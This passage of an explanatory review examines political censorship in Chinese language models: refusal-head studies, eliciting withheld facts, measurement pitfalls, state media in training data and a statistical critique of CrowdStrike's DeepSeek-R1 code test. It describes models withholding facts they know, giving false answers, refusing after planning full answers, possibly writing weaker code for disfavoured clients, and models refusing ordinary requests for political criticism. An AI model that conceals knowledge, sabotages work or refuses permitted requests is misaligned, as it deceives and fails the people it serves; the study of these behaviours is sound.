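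In a follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen3-8B that turn recognition into refusal. The model has 1,152 attention heads, small units that pass information between tokens. Frank ran it on 120 sensitive prompts, each paired with a matched control, and swapped the activations of one head at a time between the two. One head in layer 17 stood out. Giving it the control's activations on a sensitive prompt closed 1.13 percent of the gap in how the model scored a fixed reply, and the reverse swap had an effect of 0.34 percent. When Frank disabled the head, five of the six later heads he examined contributed less toward refusal.

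Frank concludes that this head helps start a refusal and that later heads amplify it. The effects are small, and he tried the swap on only ten heads, so others may matter more. Changes inside a model may also leave its answers unchanged. In Phi-4-mini, disabling the equivalent head left all 30 refusals in place, and disabling 26 heads still left 18.

These studies started from prompts that the researchers already considered sensitive. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead compared the internal representations of different models to find features that only one of them has. Without specifying what to look for, they found a feature for Chinese Communist Party alignment in Qwen3-8B and in a distilled DeepSeek model based on it, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B. Like the crawler, this method could reveal behavior that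 nobody thought to ask about, but researchers still need a separate test to show how a feature affects the model's answers.

### Missing facts and withheld facts

A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre may never have learned about it, perhaps because the developer removed it from the pretraining data. Or it may have been trained not to discuss what it learned. If the same weights produce a fact under other conditions, and nobody has supplied that fact in the meantime, the model was withholding it. If no test brings the fact out, the model could lack it, or the tests could be too weak.

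Qiu and colleagues compared R1's traces with its answers. On the 99 topics with the most deleted articles, the trace nearly always contained more of the prompt's keywords than the answer did, so R1 evidently processed these topics before leaving them out. This is only weak evidence of knowledge, because a trace can repeat words from a prompt without containing any facts about the event.

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested for specific facts. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, and the team selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They tuned their methods on 10 of these and tested on the other 90. To list the correct facts, they had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times, kept the facts that appeared at least three times, and had another model check them. That left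 more than 1,500 facts, for example, that people commemorate Tiananmen with candles and the Goddess of Democracy.

They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, asking each question ten times. A fact counted as surfaced if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it. The smaller model surfaced 26 percent of the facts originally and 73 percent after the team fine-tuned it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. The fine-tuning examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have learned them.

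Honesty training may not explain all of the improvement. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat examples also made answers more truthful, perhaps because any further training weakens the censorship. That doesn't affect the conclusion about what the models know. Training data written by the censored models generally worked better than data written by Western models, so the facts probably didn't come from a Western model.

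The model may have known some of the other 27 percent of the facts. It may still have been withholding some, and an honest answer can leave out a fact the question didn't call for. None of the team's methods eliminated false answers completely.

Two methods that required no retraining also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. All three normally scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on these questions. With either method, they mentioned more of the facts and made fewer false claims, so small Qwen models are not the only ones that withhold knowledge. The team left out R1-70B, the distilled model that Rager and colleagues had crawled, because it stated falsehoods much less often than the full R1.

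The censored models could also identify their own false answers. When the team presented a model's answer as another model's and asked whether it was accurate, the censored model judged it almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini did. This means the censored models had not simply learned the wrong history. Asking a model directly whether its own answer was inaccurate was less reliable, and the smaller Qwen model reported inaccuracy more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

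Steering experiments give more mixed evidence. When Cyberey and Evans steered their distilled model away from thought suppression, it gave reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship. Steering adds no facts, so the model already had this information. On Taiwan, the model first defended the One-China principle, then acknowledged a complex dispute under moderate steering, and called Taiwan an independent nation under stronger steering. Because Taiwan's status is contested, the last answer shows that steering can change the position a model takes as well as the facts it discloses.

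In *Detection Is Cheap*, Frank tried to remove the political direction from four models and claims that three of them then answered accurately. But human graders rated only 17 of 32 answers from those three as accurate after the change, compared with 15 of 32 before. The models had refused few of the prompts before the change, so there was little censorship to remove.

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but often got the events wrong. When asked about Tiananmen, it described Pearl Harbor. Of 96 answers, 39 percent were about the wrong event, another 20 percent gave the wrong date, and only 1 percent were accurate. Frank attributes this to Qwen3-8B storing its knowledge of these events together with the signal that they are sensitive, so that removing the signal also damages the knowledge.

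The strength of the intervention may have contributed to the wrong answers. Frank subtracted between 2 and 20 times the activations' component along the political direction. Subtracting it once would have removed it, so subtracting it eight times leaves a component seven times as large in the opposite direction. The same treatment along a different direction, for refusing harmful requests, produced no answers about the wrong event, so the damage seems specific to the political direction. An intervention this strong can destroy the model's access to a fact, so a wrong answer afterward doesn't show that the model never learned it.

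## Measuring refusals, evasions and false answers

Published tests have found that DeepSeek's models censor or slant anywhere from 5 to 88 percent of their answers. The results vary because both the models and the tests differ. Each tester chooses the questions, the language, the number of attempts, the definition of censorship, and the person or program that judges the answers. Any of these choices can change the result a great deal.

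### Refusal, evasion, framing and error

In 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported that Qwen often refused to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and reminded the user that questions should comply with the law. When CBS asked a factual question about Winnie-the-Pooh, whom dissidents have used to mock Xi Jinping, Qwen evaded it by telling the user to "use respectful language" and suggesting questions about China's development instead.

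Qwen also called Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned, a "dangerous cult". This is state-aligned framing because it presents the government's judgment as fact. Finally, Qwen answered "No, there are no forced labor camps for Uyghurs in China". This is a factual error, since human rights organizations, governments and international bodies have found large numbers of Uyghurs working in factories against their will.

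Framing is the hardest of the four to score, because every sentence in a slanted answer can be true. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes asking Qwen3 about China's international reputation. The answer listed China's work on renewable energy and poverty and stated that the world increasingly views the country positively. Pew Research Center polling shows that views of China have improved recently but remain broadly negative. A judge who checked only the listed achievements might pass the answer.

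A test that counts only refusals can give a very different result from one that also counts bias. Enkrypt AI, a security company, asked several models about 12 historical incidents, from Tiananmen to Russian interference in the 2016 US election. DeepSeek-Chat refused 88 percent of the questions on certain sensitive incidents. A small distilled model refused far fewer, but Enkrypt rated 30.57 percent of its answers as biased. Hirundo, an Israeli cybersecurity startup, used a broader measure that combined censorship, propaganda-aligned framing and political bias. CBS News reports that Qwen scored 89.8 percent on Hirundo's sensitive political prompts. Hirundo was about to release a modified Qwen with a much lower score, so it had an interest in a high starting figure.

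### Where the 85 percent figure came from

The best-known figure for R1 is that it "refused or deflected roughly 85 per cent" of prompts on politically sensitive topics in China. Free Press Journal (2026) repeated this figure from an East Asia Forum article as recently as August 2026, without identifying the prompts.

Ian Webster published *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* soon after R1's release. He is a co-founder of Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models. He started with seed questions and used synthetic data generation to expand them to 1,360 prompts, about 20 for each sensitive topic. He then sent them to R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting the model. His program counted a reply as censored if it lacked the marker that closes the reasoning trace. About 85 percent of the replies lacked it, which is the 1,156 in the title.

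Many people would not expect a model to answer some of these prompts, such as one asking for details on how to "bypass local media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei". Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83 percent of the 1,156 prompts, or roughly 960, so it would have refused at least 70 percent of Webster's full set of 1,360. The two teams detected refusals differently, but the 85 percent figure doesn't measure how much more R1 censors than an American model.

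Counting responses with no reasoning trace catches stock answers as well as open refusals. But it also includes any harmless answer that R1 gave without reasoning, and a hosting company's prompt format can affect how often that happens.

Results also vary between attempts. Ars Technica repeated one of the refused prompts for its article *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*, and R1 gave a detailed list of hypothetical ways to violate China's military security. The difference could be due to chance or to a different way of accessing the model.

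### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu chose their questions more systematically in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. They drew on events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. All 145 of their questions take the form "Please tell me about" a person, event, organization or policy, and almost none asks for help doing anything.

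They tested four Chinese models and five others, some from 2023 and some from 2025. None was a Qwen model. They put the questions to each model in random order in 100 separate conversations, although they managed fewer with Ernie Bot, the model from the search company Baidu. These are the results in Chinese:

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Average characters, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
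| BaiChuan | 60% | About 8% | 337 |
| DeepSeek | About 36% | About 22% | 386 to 425 |
| Ernie Bot | About 32% | Between 8% and 22% | 244 to 251 |
| ChatGLM | About 10% | About 8% | 447 |
| Llama 2 (two versions) | At most 2.8% | Not scored | 318 to 328 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | At most 2.8% | 6% to 10% | 382 to 998 |

A reply counted as a refusal if it was missing, or if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule would miss long stock answers like those that made up nearly all of R1's censorship in *R1dacted*, so DeepSeek's 36 percent refusal rate probably leaves out some censorship.

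An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to state that she is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. Some wrong answers disputed the premise of the question, and others left out the important information. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu acknowledge that errors can also occur because a model lacks information about a subject.

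BaiChuan's inaccuracy rate of 8 percent looks as good as those of the GPT models, but BaiChuan answered only about 40 percent of the questions. If the 8 percent is a share of all its replies, about a fifth of its actual answers were completely inaccurate. On the same assumption, about a third of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate.

The results on answer length are less convincing. Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models gave shorter answers on average even after they removed the refusals. But their supporting information shows that Ernie Bot's short answers and GPT-4o's very long ones account for much of the gap. ChatGLM and DeepSeek wrote more than Llama 2 and about as much as GPT-4.

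The study also found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Mao Zedong and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these far less often than the more sensitive ones, so their refusals were not just a result of being worse at answering questions.

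Pan and Xu think government regulation is an important cause of the Chinese models' refusals but say their study can't prove it, because they only observed existing models. The version of ChatGLM they tested, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before the Interim Measures took effect. That fits their explanation, but it is one model, and its academic origins might also explain why it refused less. They tested the models through APIs, so filters on the companies' servers may have caused some of the refusals.

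### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Anyone who scores thousands of answers needs an automatic method, and every such method gets some wrong. Pan and Xu's refusal rule agreed with human and LLM judgments over 90 percent of the time, and their accuracy scores agreed with human judgments 83 percent of the time. *Refusal Steering* describes detection by fixed patterns as fragile and uses an LLM judge instead.

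Two numbers describe how well a judge performs. Sensitivity is the share of censored answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of uncensored answers that it correctly leaves alone. A tester who knows both can estimate the true rate of censorship:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 20 percent of a model's answers. The true censorship rate is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 17.6 percent. Out of 1,000 answers, about 176 are censored. The judge correctly flags about 159 of those and wrongly flags about 41 of the 824 uncensored answers, for a total of 200.

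If the same judge flags 5 percent of another model's answers, the numerator is zero, and so is the estimated censorship rate. The judge wrongly flags 5 percent of uncensored answers, so it would flag the same share for a model that never censored anything.

The judge's specificity is also uncertain. If people checked the judge on 100 uncensored answers and it got 95 right, its true specificity could easily be 0.98, and the 5 percent result would then mean that the model censors about 3 percent of its answers. A low score may reflect a little censorship or none, and a larger sample of the model's answers won't show which unless the tester also measures the judge's specificity more precisely.

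Pan and Xu's refusal gap is much too large for this problem to explain. Their rule flagged no refusals from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, so it can't often misclassify ordinary answers as refusals. Their accuracy scores need more caution because, with 83 percent agreement, the GPT models' 6 to 10 percent rates could be mostly scoring errors. DeepSeek's 22 percent is harder to explain that way, unless the method made more errors on DeepSeek's answers.

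### How often models repeat state narratives

In September 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US government's standards institute, NIST, compared how often three DeepSeek models and four American ones agreed with false or misleading claims from the Chinese Communist Party. It reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many of these claims as the American models. The test had 190 open-ended questions about China's history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 echoed such claims at a rate of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese on one dataset.

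Because these rates are low, the judge's accuracy matters a lot. With the hypothetical judge above, the true English rate could be zero. Small errors in the American models' scores could also greatly change a ratio such as "four times as many." CAISI also has a stake in the comparison. Its job includes assessing foreign influence through the AI systems of US adversaries, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that American AI dominates.

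CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI's "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of Party talking points that a model agrees with when answering a question (CAISI, 2025). Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, with very low scores in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions and talking points since the DeepSeek evaluation, so Kimi's 26 percent isn't comparable with V3.1's 12 percent.

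The score can also miss refusals. A model that declined every question would agree with no talking points, so it would presumably score near zero. Pan and Xu would have recorded a refusal rate of 100 percent for the same model.

These results don't support the claim by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, that alignment with the Party "is deepening with every new model". Just Security attributes a similar finding to CAISI. SpeechMap's developer did find that R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, was the most censored DeepSeek model yet on criticism of the Chinese government, according to *DeepSeek’s updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds*. But in December 2025, CAISI still ranked R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, even though V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking were newer. Kimi matched it in Chinese and scored lower in English. When CAISI (2026) evaluated the newer DeepSeek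 V4 Pro, it reported on capabilities and cost but gave no alignment score.

### Language and non-Chinese models

Test results differ on which language brings out the most censorship. Pan and Xu found more in Chinese, as did CAISI. Reporters Without Borders, in *Controlling information in the age of AI*, found that three Chinese chatbots gave nearly the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin.

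One small test of Qwen3 found more slant in English than in Chinese or Danish. China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025) describes how testers asked Qwen3-Omni, three times in each language, whether negative opinion abroad endangers China's national security. In Chinese and Danish, the model openly discussed how China manages public opinion, while its English answers kept closer to the leadership's priorities. A single question can't show how Qwen3 behaves in general, but this result does show that testing only in English doesn't always find less slant.

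Models from outside China also respond differently depending on the language of the request. SpeechMap's developer gave several models 50 requests for criticism of the Chinese government, such as an essay on censorship under the Great Firewall. All Global News' *AI Responses to China Vary by Language* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less likely to comply when asked in Chinese than in English.

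In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues measured how favorable models' answers were instead of how often models refused. They asked commercial American models the same questions about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese and English. Nine human annotators, who didn't know which language each answer came from, rated the Chinese-language answer as more favorable in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The researchers have since repeated the test with current models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and report on their *Model Audit* page that every model still answered more favorably in Chinese.

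Comparing a model's answers in two languages can make a slanted model look balanced. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were judged more pro-China than its English ones only about 59 percent of the time, because the English answers were already strongly pro-China. One, for example, described the legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". When models were compared directly with each other, V4 Pro was the most pro-China in both languages.

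American models refuse requests for political criticism much more often than they refused Pan and Xu's factual questions. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions. The board sent identical requests to criticize governments to ten models, including at least one from DeepSeek. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14 percent of those about five freer countries.

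Some of the clearest differences came from American models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick did the same, and one of its refusals included the statement that criticism of government leaders could be illegal in China. The testers were in Australia, where no such law applied. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material. Five attempts at one kind of request are a small sample, but they show that a refusal about Xi isn't enough to identify a Chinese model.

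### Post-training or state media in the training data

American developers have no duty to uphold core socialist values, so that can't be why their models lean toward Beijing's positions when they answer in Chinese. The leading explanation is their training text. Gautam, a linguist at Saarland University, told a reporter for an article carried by BusinessGhana that a model trained on little Chinese-language criticism of the government is less likely to produce such criticism.

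To trace this influence, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text. They found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media between 3 and 10 percent of the time, which suggests that their training data included such text.

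The team then tested the effect of this material on Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model whose training data had included little or no Chinese state media. They continued its pretraining on 6,400 state-media documents. The new version's answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. After 64,000 documents, the model described China as democratic, while the original had called it an autocracy. The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers without any censorship training, but not how much of the slant in Qwen or DeepSeek comes from it.

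Post-training is a better explanation for refusals. State media articles contain propaganda, but not examples of a chatbot apologizing and declining to answer. Lin's results for models built on Qwen 2's base version also point to post-training, as do the refusals about China that appeared when DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama. Missing information can't explain all of Qwen3's false answers either, since Casademunt and colleagues found that the model sometimes answers correctly on the same subjects.

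The source of favorable framing is much less clear. China Media Project tried to show that Alibaba had trained the favorable framing into Qwen3. Its testers asked the model about China's international reputation and made its reasoning begin with a sentence about remembering its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China". The model then listed rules, including to keep the answer positive and avoid any negative statements. When the testers substituted the United States, Kenya or Belgium for China, the rules were to use neutral and objective language.

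The comparison with other countries is good evidence that Qwen3 treats China differently, but weak evidence of the cause, because the testers wrote into their sentence that fine-tuning had supplied rules about China. A language model will usually continue such a sentence with something plausible, whether or not its developer trained it on those rules. A model whose training data included a lot of state media might produce the same list.

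Pan and Xu's comparison of languages can't settle whether training data is the main cause either. They reasoned that if it were, censorship should be much worse in Chinese than in English. But Waight and colleagues found that the effect of state media in their Llama experiment spread to other languages, though most strongly to those with similar writing systems. A Chinese developer that trained on a lot of state media could therefore produce a model that is slanted in English too.

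A better test would compare a base model with its finished version. A base model may not answer questions reliably, but a researcher could give it the opening of an encyclopedia entry on Falun Gong and let it continue. If the base model wrote a neutral entry and the finished model called the group a cult, the change must have come from post-training. If both called it a cult, the framing was already there after pretraining. The researcher could also give a Chinese and an American base model identical post-training and see whether a difference remained. Researchers can run both experiments on open-weight models whose developers also publish the base version.

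Even these experiments would not establish what the developer intended. A company can pass on a slant by accident, by fine-tuning a model on answers from an older, censored one, or on purpose, by shaping the pretraining data. Pan and Xu report that in 2025 China's internet regulator announced that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages, after a campaign against the misuse of AI. If such rules kept critical articles out of pretraining, the base model would already have the slant. Outsiders would need to see the training data to tell whether the company had chosen to exclude those articles or the slant was an ordinary effect of a censored internet.

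## CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1's code

Most tests of Chinese models use political questions. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, is the best-known test of whether politics also affects unrelated work. CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write ordinary programs and varied only the description of the client. It reported that R1 wrote insecure code more often when the client was connected to Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

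### How the test worked

CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and avoided DeepSeek's app and API, whose filters might have affected the results. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks across ten areas of security, including databases, web development and cryptography. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and usually then described a client, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The client was irrelevant to the task, so it should not have affected the code.

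CrowdStrike drew the descriptions from two lists. One contained 13 named organizations, including CrowdStrike, and 12 general contexts, such as a healthcare provider, an industrial control system or no context. The other had nine options: the USA, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, the South China Sea disputes, Uyghurs, Falun Gong, the Islamic State, and no place or group. CrowdStrike tested 121 configurations but doesn't explain how it combined the lists. The total fits if it used each named organization alone and paired every general context with every option on the second list (13 + 12 × 9 = 121).

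CrowdStrike wrote 50 tasks in 121 configurations each, for a total of 6,050 prompts. It sent each prompt to DeepSeek-R1 five times and collected 30,250 responses. It also sent the same prompts to several other models.

An LLM judge then scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen responses on the same scale. The judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code, with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are vulnerable with the share of vulnerable responses the judge flags. CrowdStrike doesn't say which scores counted as vulnerable.

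### R1's results for different clients

R1 produced vulnerable code 19 percent of the time with nothing added to the system prompt. Uren (2025) noted in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that this was close to the 16 percent for a Western open-source model. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent.

CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent. The rise is 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent of the baseline. Nearly three-quarters of the responses with the Tibet prompt had no severe flaw, according to the judge, though a reader could take "50 percent" to mean that half the code was insecure. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that R1's efficacy "declined dramatically" when it encountered politically sensitive slogans, but the decline was modest and the triggers were names of places and groups,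 not slogans.

The *Washington Post* reported on the research in September 2025, two months before CrowdStrike published its own account, and included some figures that CrowdStrike left out. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes those figures, and the table combines them with CrowdStrike's. The counts are estimates based on 50 tasks and five attempts per configuration.

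| Client in the system prompt | Vulnerable code | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 48 of 250 |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% | 57 of 250 |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | 68 of 250 |
| An industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% | 40 of 95 answered |

The second row appears to be the result with no place or group named. If so, it is a fairer comparison for Tibet than the 19 percent baseline, because its prompt differs from the Tibet prompt only in leaving out Tibet. Nearly half of the 8.2-point rise then came from mentioning an industrial control system, and mentioning Tibet added the other 4.4 points.

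The Islamic State figure must have a different denominator. R1 refused 61 percent of requests for the Islamic State, which leaves too few answers for 42.1 percent of all requests to have produced flawed code, unless R1 refused far fewer in this context. CrowdStrike probably calculated the percentage only from the roughly 95 requests that R1 answered. The effect is the largest in either account, but it is weak evidence of Chinese political influence. Western models also refuse to help the Islamic State, and any model might have learned to treat it as a malicious client.

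### Whether the Tibet figure could be chance

CrowdStrike did not publish a significance test for the Tibet result. The calculations below are not the company's, but anyone can check them against its published figures.

The Tibet figure of 27.2 percent is 68 of 250 responses. If the 19 percent baseline also comes from 250 responses, the overall rate is about 23.1 percent, and a simple test of two proportions gives

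z = (0.272 − 0.19) / √(0.231 × 0.769 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 2.2

The p-value is about 0.03, meaning that if mentioning a Tibetan control system had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 3 percent of the time. Many researchers would call that significant if it were the only comparison they had planned.

But CrowdStrike had 120 configurations to compare with the baseline. If none of them had an effect, about six would still fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a strict but common remedy, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.0004. The Tibet result's p-value is well above that. Even if CrowdStrike had measured the baseline so many times that the 19 percent was exact, p would be about 0.001, which is still above the threshold.

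If R1's true rate were 19 percent in every configuration, each measured rate would still vary by a few points, and the highest of 120 would typically be about 25 percent. A tester who reported only that rate would appear to have found a harmful trigger. The Tibet result is even weaker when compared with the 22.8 percent for an industrial control system with no place named (z about 1.1, p about 0.26).

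CrowdStrike would not have needed a Bonferroni correction for the other 119 prompts if it had singled out the one about a Tibetan control system before seeing the results, but nothing in the published account indicates that it did. The research began with a general question about the security risks of using R1 as a coding assistant, according to CrowdStrike's description of a podcast with Stefan Stein, who manages the data science team responsible.

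The simple test also assumes that the 250 responses are independent, but they come from 50 tasks with five attempts each, and R1 may get a task it finds difficult wrong all five times. This makes the sample less informative than 250 separate tasks would be. But CrowdStrike used the same tasks with and without the trigger, so it could compare results task by task and remove much of the variation between tasks. The right p-value could be higher or lower than 0.03, depending on results for individual tasks that CrowdStrike hasn't published.

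Frank found a similar small-sample problem in a test of political refusals. With eight test items, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to refuse questions sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party 88 percentage points more often than matched questions. With 32 items, the gap was 9 points. For DeepSeek's V3-0324, the gap went from 75 points to −3.

### The pooled results CrowdStrike left out

CrowdStrike's data could support a much stronger test. If CrowdStrike paired Tibet with all 12 general contexts, it has about 3,000 responses that mention Tibet and another 3,000 that mention no place or group. With samples that large, a rise from 20 to 23 percent would give a p-value of about 0.005, low enough to remain significant after correcting for eight places and groups. Dependence between responses would still matter, but comparing responses within tasks could account for it.

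CrowdStrike may well have done this. It reports that several modifiers had statistically significant effects and that mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. But in its written account, CrowdStrike gives no pooled rates or p-values and doesn't say which test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. Outsiders can't tell whether mentioning Tibet raised the rate of insecure code in most contexts or mainly in one.

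Uren raised this objection a week after publication, writing that CrowdStrike "might be cherry-picking particularly egregious results". He pointed out that the company gave a rate for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings, and he assumed that those results were less bad. The preview partly supports his guess, since it described requests for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong as only "somewhat more apt" to produce low-quality code.

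Even a convincing pooled result would not show whether politics caused the effect. A commenter on Slashdot asked whether mentioning other groups had the same effect, because any irrelevant detail can distract a reasoning model. CrowdStrike's list doesn't allow that comparison, because its only uncontroversial place is the United States and it has no ordinary religious or ethnic group to compare with Falun Gong or the Uyghurs. A better list would also include, for example, clients based in Bolivia or run by Methodists.

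Other research shows why such controls matter. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B 18 descriptions of the programmer they were helping, varying the programmer's nationality, gender and experience. Gemini solved programming puzzles correctly slightly less often with a description than without one, while GPT-OSS did better with every description. Adding a description changed the results whoever it described. The team found no systematic pattern in security flaws, but such puzzles offer fewer chances to mishandle a password than CrowdStrike's tasks did.

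In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) developed a test that would suit CrowdStrike's data. They had seven non-Chinese models write more than 30 million Python programs while adopting identities that included 112 countries. For each model and set of tasks, they measured how much the average result varied between countries. They then shuffled the results within each task 1,000 times to remove any link to a country, and measured the variation again.

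Before this check, country appeared to matter more than gender or occupation in 12 of 14 combinations of model and task set. After it, the typical variation between countries was no greater than in the shuffled data. The comparison had exaggerated the effect of country because each country had relatively few programs. The study mainly measured how closely a program resembled a reference solution, so it doesn't rule out an effect on security. But CrowdStrike could run the same check on its existing scores without generating more code.

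### What errors by the judge could do

An accuracy of 91 percent on 85 responses means the judge got about eight wrong. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many of those were false alarms rather than missed flaws, which makes a large difference to the baseline. If F1 refers to vulnerable code, as it usually would, the judge correctly flagged about 32 of the 85. R1's true baseline would then be about 5 percent instead of 19 if all eight errors were false alarms, and about 24 percent if all eight were missed flaws.

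If the judge made these errors equally often for every client, they would make a real difference between clients look smaller, but wouldn't create one. However, R1's code can contain the client's name in comments, page titles or variable names, and the judge might score a program more harshly if it contains the words "Islamic State". The check on 85 responses can't rule this out, because it covered fewer responses than there were configurations. A simple safeguard would be to remove every trace of the client from the code before scoring, but CrowdStrike doesn't mention doing this.

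### The Uyghur app and the football fan site

In one of CrowdStrike's examples, it asked R1 for PHP code to handle PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. R1 produced invalid PHP that contained secret values and read users' data insecurely, along with a claim that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". Without the Tibetan client, R1 wrote a secure program. CrowdStrike presents this pair as an illustration, and five attempts at the same task can easily produce both a good and a bad program without any trigger.

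In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community, using a longer prompt that contained several of the suspected triggers. R1 built a complete app called "Uyghurs Unchained", with a sign-up form, a user database and an administrators' page. But the app never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page and see sensitive data about the users. Such a flaw could be dangerous for a community under state surveillance. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35 percent of the attempts, R1 stored passwords with weak protection or none.

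When CrowdStrike asked for a football fan club's website instead, R1 made mistakes that CrowdStrike describes as much less severe. This is a better control than a prompt with no client, since both requests describe a community. But CrowdStrike doesn't report how many times it ran either prompt, how often the fan site lacked a login check, or whether the two prompts asked for the same features. An app that stores sensitive records also gives a model more ways to fail than a fan page does. The follow-up therefore justifies a larger matched test but can't replace one.

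### Refusals after a finished plan

The evidence on refusals is stronger. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. If Falun Gong appeared in all 12 general contexts, R1 refused about 1,350 of 3,000 requests, far too many to attribute to chance. According to the preview, the only other client on the list that R1 refused outright was the Islamic State. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* wrongly reported that half of all politically sensitive prompts led to a refusal.

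CrowdStrike read the reasoning traces for these refusals. R1 sometimes wrote that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group" and that helping might be against policies, but that it would focus on the technical side. The traces included a detailed plan, often with system requirements and pieces of code. R1's entire answer after the trace was "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." CrowdStrike calls this behavior R1's "intrinsic kill switch".

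No outside filter was present, so the refusal came from the weights. The traces also show that R1 can refuse without thought suppression, since in these cases it reasoned at length and had everything it needed to answer.

R1 could produce these results without a separate mechanism that cuts off the answer, although the name "kill switch" suggests one. CrowdStrike didn't examine R1's internal activity. After the marker that ends the trace, R1 chooses the next word as it always does, and training may have made an apology likely at that point whenever Falun Gong appears in the prompt. CrowdStrike also doesn't report how many of the refusals followed a full plan.

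Refusals also complicate the security figures, because any vulnerability rate for Falun Gong requests can cover only those that R1 answered. If R1 tends to refuse either the simple tasks or the difficult ones, the programs it does write will differ in security from programs for the full set of requests, for reasons unrelated to sabotage or bias.

### The failed replication

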